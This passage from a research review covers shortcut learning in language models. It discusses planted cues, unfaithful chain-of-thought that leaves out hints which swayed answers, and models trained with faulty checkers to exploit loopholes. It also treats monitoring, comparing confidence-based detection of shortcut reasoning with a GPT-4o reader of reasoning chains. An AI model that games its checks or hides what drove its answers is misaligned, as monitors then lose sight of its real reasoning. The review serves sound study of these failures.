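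| Planted cue | BERT | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 83.4 → 35.3 | 76.1 → 44.2 | 67.5 → 56.5 | 71.4 → 48.5 |
| Phrases meaning "honestly" | 82.6 → 48.9 | 65.6 → 57.2 | 75.2 → 73.0 | 76.5 → 57.4 |
| Country or city | 84.5 → 41.8 | 74.0 → 72.1 | 71.8 → 70.8 | 77.8 → 76.7 |
| Formal or casual | 80.5 → 31.3 | 70.7 → 34.8 | 75.4 → 39.8 | 73.5 → 42.1 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 64.2 → 19.2 | 57.3 → 25.9 | 49.6 → 15.7 | 56.9 → 20.2 |
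| Aroma or appearance discussed | 78.6 → 65.8 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 77.9 → 75.9 | 72.1 → 70.2 |
| Aroma liked or disliked | 90.5 → 69.4 | 79.7 → 77.2 | 78.8 → 69.9 | 66.7 → 44.1 |

The Llama models almost ignored the country and city names, which misled BERT badly. They were much more vulnerable to style, and when the two authors' styles were reversed, they did about as badly as BERT. Model size had no consistent effect. The word "honestly" hurt Llama2-13B less than Llama2-7B on the emotion task, but on Yelp it lowered the larger model's score by 56 points and the smaller model's by only four. A difference that large may have more to do with how the fine-tuning went than with size.

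The style results may exaggerate the models' reliance on the cue. An excited comment rewritten in Hemingway's clipped style may no longer sound excited, so a model could misread it even if it had learned no link between author and emotion. Zhou and colleagues accept that rewriting may have changed some labels but doubt that this affects their conclusions. Training another model on the same rewritten texts, with style and label unrelated, would show how much of the drop comes from the rewriting.

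In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on MMLU exam questions where C was the right answer about 75% of the time, then tested it on questions whose right answers were evenly spread. About 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on a balanced set. An uneven answer key can therefore create position bias, in this case a preference for one letter. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, so the preference seems mostly to have affected questions the model would have missed anyway, as the tie-breaking account of position bias predicts.

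Their second cue did far more damage. They trained the model on questions that need facts from several documents, and before each question they put a passage about the right answer that did not state it outright. Accuracy was close to 100% when the test included such passages, but fell to 13% without them and almost to zero when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

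Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the training method, in which internal vectors gradually replace the model's written reasoning steps. The errors rose sharply when the vectors were first used, but by then the model had also had more training on the cue.

### Sentence patterns tied to kinds of fact

A cue can also be grammatical. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, whose training data is public, on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. For example, a place and its country appeared in sentences such as "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", while a work and its genre appeared in sentences with a different grammatical structure.

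When the test used the usual pattern for a kind of fact, the models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly. With a pattern from another subject area, they completed 40% to 51%, and the 13B model did no better than the 1B model. Replacing key words with their opposites in the usual pattern made almost no difference, but filling that pattern with random words cut accuracy to between 13% and 24%. The paper's opening example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical of its main results.

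This experiment shows that models of all three sizes easily learn to associate a sentence pattern with a kind of fact, but it is less clear that they were wrong to do so. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording neutral, so a sentence stated only that X had some connection with Y. Paris, for example, is connected with France, the Seine and fashion. Apart from X itself, the pattern was the only sign of which connection the sentence was about. Once the patterns are swapped, the question no longer has the clear right answer that Geirhos and colleagues required of a good shifted test. The result with opposites is better evidence of a shortcut, because there the models ignored a change in meaning.

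Shaib and colleagues also looked for the same effect in FlanV2, a set of instructions built from fixed templates that was part of OLMo-2's real training data. On a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on reworded prompts from "in-domain" templates and 48% on "cross-domain" ones. However, they classed a template as in-domain for an item if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. A model will usually do better on a reworded prompt if it got the original right, so this sorting would produce a gap even if the model had learned no such association. GPT-4o had a similar gap, but they call that result speculative because they don't know whether its training data included FlanV2.

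### A cue for using a tool

In reinforcement learning, a planted cue can affect what a model does before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which web search helps to answer, and 500 maths problems, for which it could run Python code. The reward depended only on the final answer. In some runs, every factual question carried a cue that suggested searching, such as a fake web-index label. In others, every maths problem carried a cue that suggested programming, such as a code notebook header.

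They then gave the model each test question with and without the cue and measured

Δ = share of questions on which it used the tool with the cue − share without the cue

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that need no search, the model searched on 40.1% of problems with the web-index tag and 0.9% without it, so Δ was 39.2 percentage points. On harder maths problems, Δ was 19.9 percentage points. The searches hardly affected accuracy on GSM8K, which was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it. Final-answer scores alone would therefore have shown almost no sign of the behaviour, and the reward did little to discourage it for the same reason.

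The programming cues had almost no such effect. On factual questions from the same source as the training questions, they changed Python use by −0.3 to 5.2 points. The largest change was close to the 4.1 points for a model trained without the cue.

Yang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what the model had learned to do well. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. The cue was present each time a successful search earned a reward, so training could strengthen the link between the cue and searching. The model did not learn to use Python effectively, so training had no successful behaviour to link to the programming cues.

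The programming cues may just have been weaker, which the researchers tested by swapping the cues. Search cues on maths problems still did not lead to needless use of Python. Programming cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search. A cue therefore seems to work only if the model has learned to use the tool well and the cue's meaning suits that tool. This is plausible, but it rests on one model, one training run per condition and one tool that the model learned to use well. A stronger test would use maths problems on which the model does improve, and check whether the programming cues then work.

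### Sums that can skip a step

A model can also learn to bypass its own working. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small models from scratch on sums of the form

(a ± b) × c → d × c → o

where d is the result of the bracket and o is the answer. All the arithmetic is modulo 38, meaning that only the remainder after division by 38 counts. For example, (9 − 4) × 19 becomes 5 × 19 = 95, which leaves a remainder of 19.

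Some values of c fix the answer or narrow it down. If c is 0, the answer is always 0. If c is 19, the answer is 0 when d is even and 19 when d is odd. Wang and colleagues also count c = 2 as a shortcut, though it only guarantees an even answer. The training data also favored skipping the middle step, because a random number replaced d in 10% of the examples, but replaced a or b in only 1%. A model avoids the errors in d if it gets the answer from c or computes it directly from the original sum. The middle step then does little to improve the model's predictions, so training does little to reinforce its use.

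To test whether a model used the middle step, Wang and colleagues replaced d with a random number and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. Answers stayed the same more often when c was 0, 2 or 19 than across all sums. (They state the reverse once in their main text, but their figure caption and other measures agree with this direction.) They conclude that shortcuts make the written steps less faithful, meaning that the answer depends less on those steps.

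Much of this difference would appear even in a model that always used the middle step. When c is 0, multiplying any d by c gives 0, so changing d can't change a correct calculation. When c is 19, a random d gives the same answer half the time, and when c is 2, one time in 19. For a model that computed every step perfectly, the share of unchanged answers would be

(1 + 1/2 + 1/19) / 3 ≈ 52%

on the shortcut sums, compared with about 8% across all values of c. The measure therefore needs this baseline before it can show that a model skipped anything. Other experiments in the paper, with a modulus of 97 and no such special values, are better evidence. With the same error rates, a model first followed the middle step and was right about 90% of the time, then learned to ignore it and reached about 99%.

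### A remedy based on gradients

If planted cues can teach a shortcut, they can also be used to test remedies. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, try to detect harmful training examples from their gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which it would change the model's parameters. They compare it with the average gradient on a separate validation set where the shortcut doesn't work. If A is the agreement between the two directions, from −1 to 1, and R is the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer rather than the reasoning steps, then

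S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

weight = exp(−3S)

An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.6 and counts for 17% of its normal weight. The method also edits the gradients of suspicious examples, removing the part that lies along the validation gradient and shrinking the part that comes from the answer. The first edit removes a harmful part when A is negative, but it removes a helpful part when A is between 0 and 0.3, which is hard to justify.

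The experiments tested the method on three artificial yes-or-no tasks. In one, the right rule was to check whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether a is at least 5. The labels followed the shortcut in 70% of the training examples and the right rule in 30%. The table gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the test items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
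|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Removing examples the model is very confident about | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| Removing examples with a harmful estimated influence | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| Reweighting only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Gradient editing only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| Full method | 92.5% | 87.9% |

The full method beat all eleven alternatives, and the two partial versions show that both components contributed. The method used 500 validation examples that all followed the right rule, but Cao and colleagues did not report results for an important control, a model simply trained on those examples. McCoy and colleagues had already brought BERT close to 100% on HANS by adding suitable examples to its training data, so this simpler remedy might have worked well here too.

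The size of the gain is also uncertain. The main experiment gave 87.9% where the shortcut fails, but the same settings gave 74.2% when Cao and colleagues compared different settings, and they don't explain the difference. If the labels followed the shortcut even where it was wrong, as their description suggests, the model given ordinary fine-tuning was also trained on many incorrect labels, which is a different problem from a misleading cue in correctly labelled data. The model had only 3.2 million parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method would help a large language model.

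### From planted cues to natural data

Experimenters choose cues that are easy to notice and usually make them very reliable. The results can depend heavily on that reliability. When Yang and colleagues varied how often one of their cues appeared with factual questions, needless searches on the harder maths problems rose by 21.7 points at 100% and 11.7 points at 80%, but did not rise at 70%. They did only one run at each level, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

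How often a cue must go with the answer before a model learns to rely on it varies from cue to cue. In MNLI, about 89% of the sentence pairs that bear on the word-overlap rule support it, which is as strong as many planted correlations. But reward models trained on the WebGPT comparisons learned to strongly favour longer answers, although the longer answer had won only 56% of the time. Experiments with planted cues therefore show that a model can learn a particular shortcut under particular conditions, but not how often models learn it from natural training data. To find that out, researchers would have to measure how often the cue goes with the answer in the real data, break the correlation and train the model again. This is very expensive for pretraining data, and outsiders can attempt it only with models such as OLMo-2, whose training data is public.

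## Evidence from internal computations and written reasoning

Editing a test item can show that a cue changed a model's answer, but not how. To study the process, researchers examine the activity inside the network, or read the chain of thought and check whether it mentions the cue. Most studies of internal activity use simple arithmetic, because the correct procedure is familiar and easy to compare with what the model does.

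### Finding the parts that produce an answer

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each position. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

Researchers can change activations while the model runs. For example, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, ran a model on "21 + 17 =" and recorded its activations. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activation of one component with the recorded one. If this makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the component influences the answer. The technique is called activation patching, and they measured its effect as

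effect = ½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P* is the probability after it. If the replacement doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158, the effect is 1.

A researcher can also switch a component off by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. If the model then fails, it needed that component. Switching off everything except a chosen set of components, called a circuit, tests whether that set is enough to do the task. By contrast, a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from activations, shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

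### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on arithmetic problems with two numbers. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the upper half of the network build up the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. For 226 − 68, several such neurons together give 158 the highest score, though none would be enough alone. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one pattern. Nikankin and colleagues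 conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

To test this, they switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. Switching off neurons whose patterns fitted a particular sum reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other important neurons. Sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than sums it got right, but those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less.

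This is good evidence that the neurons help produce the answers, but weaker evidence that the labels describe them fully. People chose the list of patterns, and a neuron counted as a match if its activity overlapped with a pattern by more than 60%. The paper also states that its circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance before the researchers narrowed it to individual neurons. That figure compares the score of the right answer with the highest score of any answer, so it does not mean the circuit alone gets 96% of sums right.

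### 36 + 59 by two paths

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds numbers. Because a single neuron in such a model often has several unrelated functions, the researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), that trains a more interpretable "replacement model" to imitate the original's blocks of neurons. The replacement model's units, called features, are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers chart which features activate which others on a given prompt, then test the chart by altering features in the original model.

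For 36 + 59, two paths run in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path fixes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95. The model answers 95, which is closer. A child adding in columns would write down 5, carry the 1 and then add 3, 5 and 1. The traced paths contain no carrying step, because the estimate supplies the tens digit.

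The estimate does not have to be exact. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the one nearest to the estimate is the right sum as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would have led to the wrong sum, 85.

The last-digit features also work outside ordinary sums. In one text, the model had to predict the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for 6 and 9 was active again. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature helps determine the last digit.

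It is less clear how typical the example is. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They add that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

### Later work on addition

Some 2026 research suggests a more general procedure than "a bag of heuristics" implies. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Switching off these neurons cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer instead cut it only to 86%.

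Each group of these neurons tracks the sum in cycles with a fixed length of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The group with cycle length 5 cannot distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, but the group with cycle length 20 can. A single neuron that responds to odd sums looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but the groups together look like a method for adding any two numbers within a certain range. The two accounts may therefore describe much the same mechanism at different levels of detail.

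The model's internal computation can also be correct when its final answer is wrong. Feucht and colleagues took questions about months that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, and transferred its internal result into a plain addition prompt. In 63% of these tests, the model then gave the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

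Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models used many of the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that failures in one format mostly come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from the use of a different circuit. This conclusion is reasonable, but the copied activations came from a run that was about to give the right answer, so the repair does not show what went wrong in the failed run. The model may have misread the problem before it began to calculate.

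In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) compared how far cyclic features like those in Llama-3.1-8B account for different models' control over their answers. When they changed only the directions in the network's activity that best fitted such cycles, they achieved 84% of the full effect in Llama-3.1-8B but only 23% in Google's Gemma4-12B. A mechanism found in one model may therefore play a much smaller part in another.

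Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, objects that most studies of addition circuits ignore carrying, which is essential to the standard method. Using probes, Dalton could read the carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, a model with public training data. Dalton then tried to change a carry inside the model, using pairs of sums chosen so that only one digit of the answer should change. The more successful method produced the expected answer in 12.5% of 64 cases for the fully trained model and 1.6% for an earlier version, while activation patching never produced it. Dalton notes that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places, or that the model may not represent carries in the assumed way. The second possibility fits the traced example of 36 + 59, which has no separate carrying step.

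### Are narrow rules shortcuts?

A narrow rule is a shortcut in the classical sense only if it depends on a correlation that can break. For example, "multiply when the problem mentions a discount" is a shortcut because it gives a wrong answer whenever the discount is irrelevant. The last-digit rule in 36 + 59 is not a shortcut, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5, however the test problems change. The rule gives only the last digit, so the model also needs the estimate to get the full answer.

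The combination of rules can still fail when test problems differ from those in training. If the estimates become less precise for larger numbers, a model could do well on two-digit sums and badly on longer ones. It seems better to call this the limit of an otherwise sound method, because no cue would have misled the model, though it might count as a shortcut under the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues.

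Queloz and Beckmann (2026) similarly argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that understanding need not reside in a single mechanism. A collection of partial mechanisms can be enough if it reflects the real structure of the subject, if the model reliably uses it where it applies, and if it controls the output. The last two conditions matter because a model may contain a sound mechanism but produce its output with a worse one.

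Sound reasoning and a shortcut can also contribute to the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". One path in the model went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and another went directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the two-step path did influence the answer. The direct path is more like a shortcut, since it would favour the wrong answer if the question were about the capital of the country containing Dallas. For this prompt, it makes more sense to ask how much each path contributed than whether the model used a shortcut.

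A model may have several circuits for the same task, so finding one made of heuristics doesn't prove that the model lacks a more general method. Queloz and Beckmann describe a study of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which twenty searches found several circuits that could each do the same task but shared few connections.

### Cues that the chain of thought omits

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but its internal features showed the same two paths as before. The model had probably learned from its training text how people explain addition, which is a different skill from adding. Claude gave this explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer the way a chain of thought written beforehand can.

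There is some evidence that written reasoning contributes to a model's answer. Dalton took chains of thought written by three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B and had each version complete them with an answer. All three did better with chains from the final version, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so the written steps evidently contained useful information. This will not hold for every model, since a tiny model trained on modular sums learned to ignore its own middle step.

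Even a useful chain of thought can omit an important influence. In the best-known demonstration, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always A. Models were then drawn to A on a new question and wrote reasoning to support it, without mentioning the pattern. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, a later paper with Turpin among its authors, extended the test to nine cues. For most of the cues, they measured

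biased reasoning rate = share choosing a particular wrong answer with the cue − share choosing it without the cue

For GPT-3.5, the rate was 23 percentage points when the user suggested the wrong answer. It was 52 points when a black square stood beside the right answers in the examples and beside a wrong answer in the new question. The researchers read 1,040 answers that followed a cue and found no mention of most kinds of cue. GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of the cases they checked.

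Checking the written steps would often not reveal that a cue in the prompt had influenced the answer. On a question about oil spills, GPT-3.5 normally wrote that a spill reduces the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favoured the opposite answer, it wrote that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. On MMLU, 27% of its responses followed a cue to the wrong answer and gave logically valid reasoning for it.

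Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on prompts in which a user suggested an answer, paired with the reasoning the model had written without the suggestion. The rate for suggested answers fell from 23 points to 3. The average for the other eight cues fell from 43 to 27, while ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers lowered it to 38. Position bias hardly changed. The method makes a model less sensitive to cues but does not train it to mention them.

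Reasoning models mention cues more often, though not reliably. Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

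*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model's answer. The model mentioned the hint only in its thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both its thinking text and its final response in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the final responses would therefore miss most of the references. However, the study used keywords to identify references, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it affected the answer.

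An unmentioned cue may also be only one of several influences. Suppose a model is almost equally likely to choose A or B, and a hint leads it to choose B. The hint changed the answer, but most of the support for B may have come from the reasons the model wrote down. Some answers might also have changed after any edit to the prompt. Leaving out the hint is still a serious problem for anyone monitoring the model, because the chain of thought doesn't show what would have changed the answer.

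### Confidence that rises too early

A model that gets its answer from a hint may settle on that answer long before reaching it in its written reasoning. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this early commitment to detect shortcuts that are not visible in the text. They count a response as shortcut reasoning if its answer passes the check with a hint or loophole present but fails without it.

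The researchers created such responses in three ways. In some prompts, they wrote that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a given value. They also used reinforcement learning to train a model on prompts with a hidden hint, such as a maths question whose question number was also its answer. Finally, they trained models with a faulty checker, which in maths accepted the right answer or any multiple of 5.

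To follow the model's confidence, they cut off the chain of thought after each step and made the model begin its answer. They then calculated

confidence = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. This is the negative of entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, so values closer to zero mean greater confidence. If four tokens are equally likely, the confidence is −1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is −0.17. The area under the curve of confidence across the steps gives each response its score, which is higher when the model commits early.

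The table shows how well the score separated shortcut responses from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task and source of the shortcut | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, stated hint | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Maths, hidden hint | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Maths, faulty checker | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Code, stated hint | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
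| Code, hidden hint | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Code, faulty checker | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The method worked well on maths when training had taught the model to use the shortcut, but only moderately well on code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that code is harder because the answers are longer. Asking a model how confident it was gave much less reliable results.

The researchers also had GPT-4o read the chains of thought for signs of shortcuts. On F1, which combines the share of shortcuts found with the share of flagged responses that are shortcuts, GPT-4o scored 0.59 to 0.66 on maths, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the confidence method. On code, GPT-4o scored 0.22 to 0.63 and the confidence method scored 0.63 to 0.80. If half of the responses were shortcuts, flagging every response would score 0.67, so the confidence method's lowest scores on code are unimpressive. The comparison also somewhat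 favours the confidence method, because the researchers tuned its threshold for F1 and GPT-4o is an old model to use as a monitor.

The definition of a shortcut misses some shortcuts and wrongly includes some ordinary reasoning. If a model copies a hint on a problem it could have solved anyway, its answer still passes without the hint, so the response does not count as a shortcut. A model might also ignore the hint and solve a problem by ordinary reasoning half the time. With one run of each version, half of its correct answers on the hinted version would then be paired with a failure on the version without the hint, and would wrongly count as shortcuts. Running each version several times would reduce this second error.

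A model may also be confident from the first step because the question is easy, whether or not the prompt contains a hint. Zhang and colleagues used only challenging maths problems, so their results do not show how often the method would raise false alarms on easy ones.

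## Whether the classical idea of a shortcut fits pretrained general-purpose models

Geirhos and colleagues had in mind networks that learn one task from one labelled dataset. Their idea of a shortcut rests on four premises:

- The model has one task, and the task has an intended solution.
- Researchers know the training distribution, and the cue predicts the label in it.
- The model's rule passes a same-distribution test and fails a shifted one.
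- The model uses the cue in place of the intended feature.

Several groups have applied the idea to language models. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) mostly covers fine-tuned models with under a billion parameters, such as BERT, which fit all four premises. The survey of in-context learning by Song and colleagues keeps the definition but divides shortcuts into "instinctive" ones, which a model brings from its training, and "acquired" ones, which it picks up from the examples in a prompt. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested prompted models on six types of shortcut and found that the models relied on them to varying degrees.

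How well the idea carries over depends on the case. The table gives a rough verdict on six of them.

| Case | One task, intended solution | Cue predicts the answer in known data | Passes ordinary test, fails shifted one | Cue replaces intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and word overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Reward models and length | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Trigger word in a prompt's examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some models |
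| Distractor clause in a maths problem | Usually | Plausible, not measured | Yes | Sometimes |
| Altered famous riddle | Disputed | Plausible, not measured | Yes | Sometimes |
| Position of an option | Yes | Not shown | No | Mostly in near ties |

### One task with an intended solution

A prompt can define a task even if the model's training did not. In the kiwi problem, nearly everyone would agree that Oliver has 190 kiwis, and the model's other abilities don't change that answer. Reward models fit the classical idea of a shortcut more directly, because developers train them only to predict which response people prefer. But "better" has no exact definition for responses, and some of the extra length that people reward consists of useful information.

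The difficulty is that the same feature can be irrelevant to one task and relevant to another. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts* defines a task as a mapping from input features to a target, with some of the features marked as relevant. A correlation between any other feature and the target is spurious, and a model that relies on one is taking a shortcut. For example, water in the background is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the water is relevant and the shape of the bird is not.

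A language model given an altered riddle has at least three possible tasks. In pretraining, its task was to continue text, and the usual continuation of a famous riddle is the famous answer. Later training rewarded it for helping users, who sometimes mistype and may have meant the original riddle. The researcher wants it to answer the words as written. Familiar wording is a good guide to the right answer in the first two tasks but is misleading in the third. A note saying that the wording is intentional largely settles which task applies, and adding one corrected some errors on altered problems. The remaining errors are better candidates for shortcuts, because a typo was no longer a reasonable explanation for the altered wording.

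*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) questions whether removing spurious correlations from classifiers is a good strategy overall. Grass is useful context for recognising a cow, and methods that improve accuracy on the worst-performing group of images often lower average accuracy.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a correlation objectionable. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlections in machine learning*, classified 287 papers by their reasons for objecting to a correlation. A paper could give more than one reason. The most common was that the correlation does not generalise to new data (44% of papers), followed by its being irrelevant to the task (36%), being harmful (28%) and not being something a person would use (18%). Only 4% relied on the usual statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious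 if it is not causal.

These reasons can conflict. Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with a rule for the last digit. Someone who objects to rules that people would not use will worry about this method, because children don't learn to add that way, even though the last-digit rule holds for every such sum. People do share a preference for long answers, but someone who cares about generalisation will worry about a reward model with that preference, because it can lead another model to pad its answers.

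Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". Their percentages depend on how they read each paper, but the main finding is convincing. It doesn't make spuriousness an arbitrary concept, because researchers can test whether a rule fails once they have stated the task and the conditions in which the model must perform it. But they often leave one or both unstated.

### Known data in which the cue predicts the answer

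For some language models, researchers can count how often a cue goes with the answer. For example, they know how often the longer response won in the WebGPT comparisons. A prompt's worked examples are a small training set that anyone can read, so the premise also fits what Song and colleagues call acquired shortcuts. Some correlations are hard to doubt even in pretraining data that nobody outside the company has seen. Most copies of the cowboy riddle on the internet, for instance, surely end with a horse named Friday.

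Position bias is a much weaker example of a classical shortcut. Calling the preference an instinctive shortcut doesn't show that position ever predicted the answer. Song and colleagues acknowledge a wider version of this problem: in most studies of in-context learning, researchers presume they already know which shortcuts to look for. A researcher who tests only for length and position may miss a cue that matters more.

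The premise fits a stage of training better than it fits a whole model. Du and colleagues describe a study that used prompts for sentence inference with RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters. Without fine-tuning, the model relied fairly little on the word-overlap rule, but it relied on the rule more as it learned from more labelled examples. The shortcut therefore seems to have come largely from the narrow dataset, and pretraining had left the model with a better approach.

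A comparison with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, supports the same conclusion. With only a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did slightly worse than fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the ordinary tests for two tasks, but better in most settings on the shifted ones. Pretraining did not remove the problem, because GPT-3 still did much better on HANS items where the overlap rule gives the right answer than on those where it does not. These models are old, but developers still fine-tune newer ones on narrow data, so the warning about fine-tuning still applies.

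### An ordinary test and a shifted one

Altered riddles produce the pattern that Geirhos and colleagues describe, if the original riddles count as the ordinary test and the altered ones as the shifted test. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the originals and about a third of the altered versions.

But the originals are not strictly a same-distribution test, because they were not drawn at random from the model's training data and the model may have memorised them. The comparison is between familiar and unfamiliar items. It is informative, but it cannot distinguish using a general rule from recalling a stored answer, which are different kinds of failure in the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues.

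The choice of shifted test also matters. Bell and Wang point out that no function can generalise to every possible distribution, yet papers rarely specify which ones matter. Suppose that one in a hundred people who type a famous riddle has changed it on purpose. A rule that always gives the famous answer will score 99%. A solver that works only from the text, and correctly answers 70% of the originals and 90% of the altered riddles, will score about 70%. On a test where half of the riddles are altered, the rule will score 50% and the solver 80%.

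Giving the famous answer is therefore a poor rule for the researcher's test but a good one for these users. Recalling the answer and then checking whether it fits the text would be even better. It is harder to defend a model that is misled by a distractor clause, because real documents contain many irrelevant numbers, and a model that uses them all will make mistakes outside the laboratory.

Position bias fails this premise as well, because always choosing A does no better than guessing on an ordinary test with evenly spread answers.

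### A cue alongside a sound method

BERT's zero score on pairs with swapped subjects and objects suggests that word overlap had almost completely replaced grammar in its judgments of those sentences. Some language models have come close to this with planted cues, such as GPT2-large, which scored far below chance when the trigger word pointed to the wrong answer. More often, language models get some of the misleading items right, so the cue has not fully replaced the intended feature.

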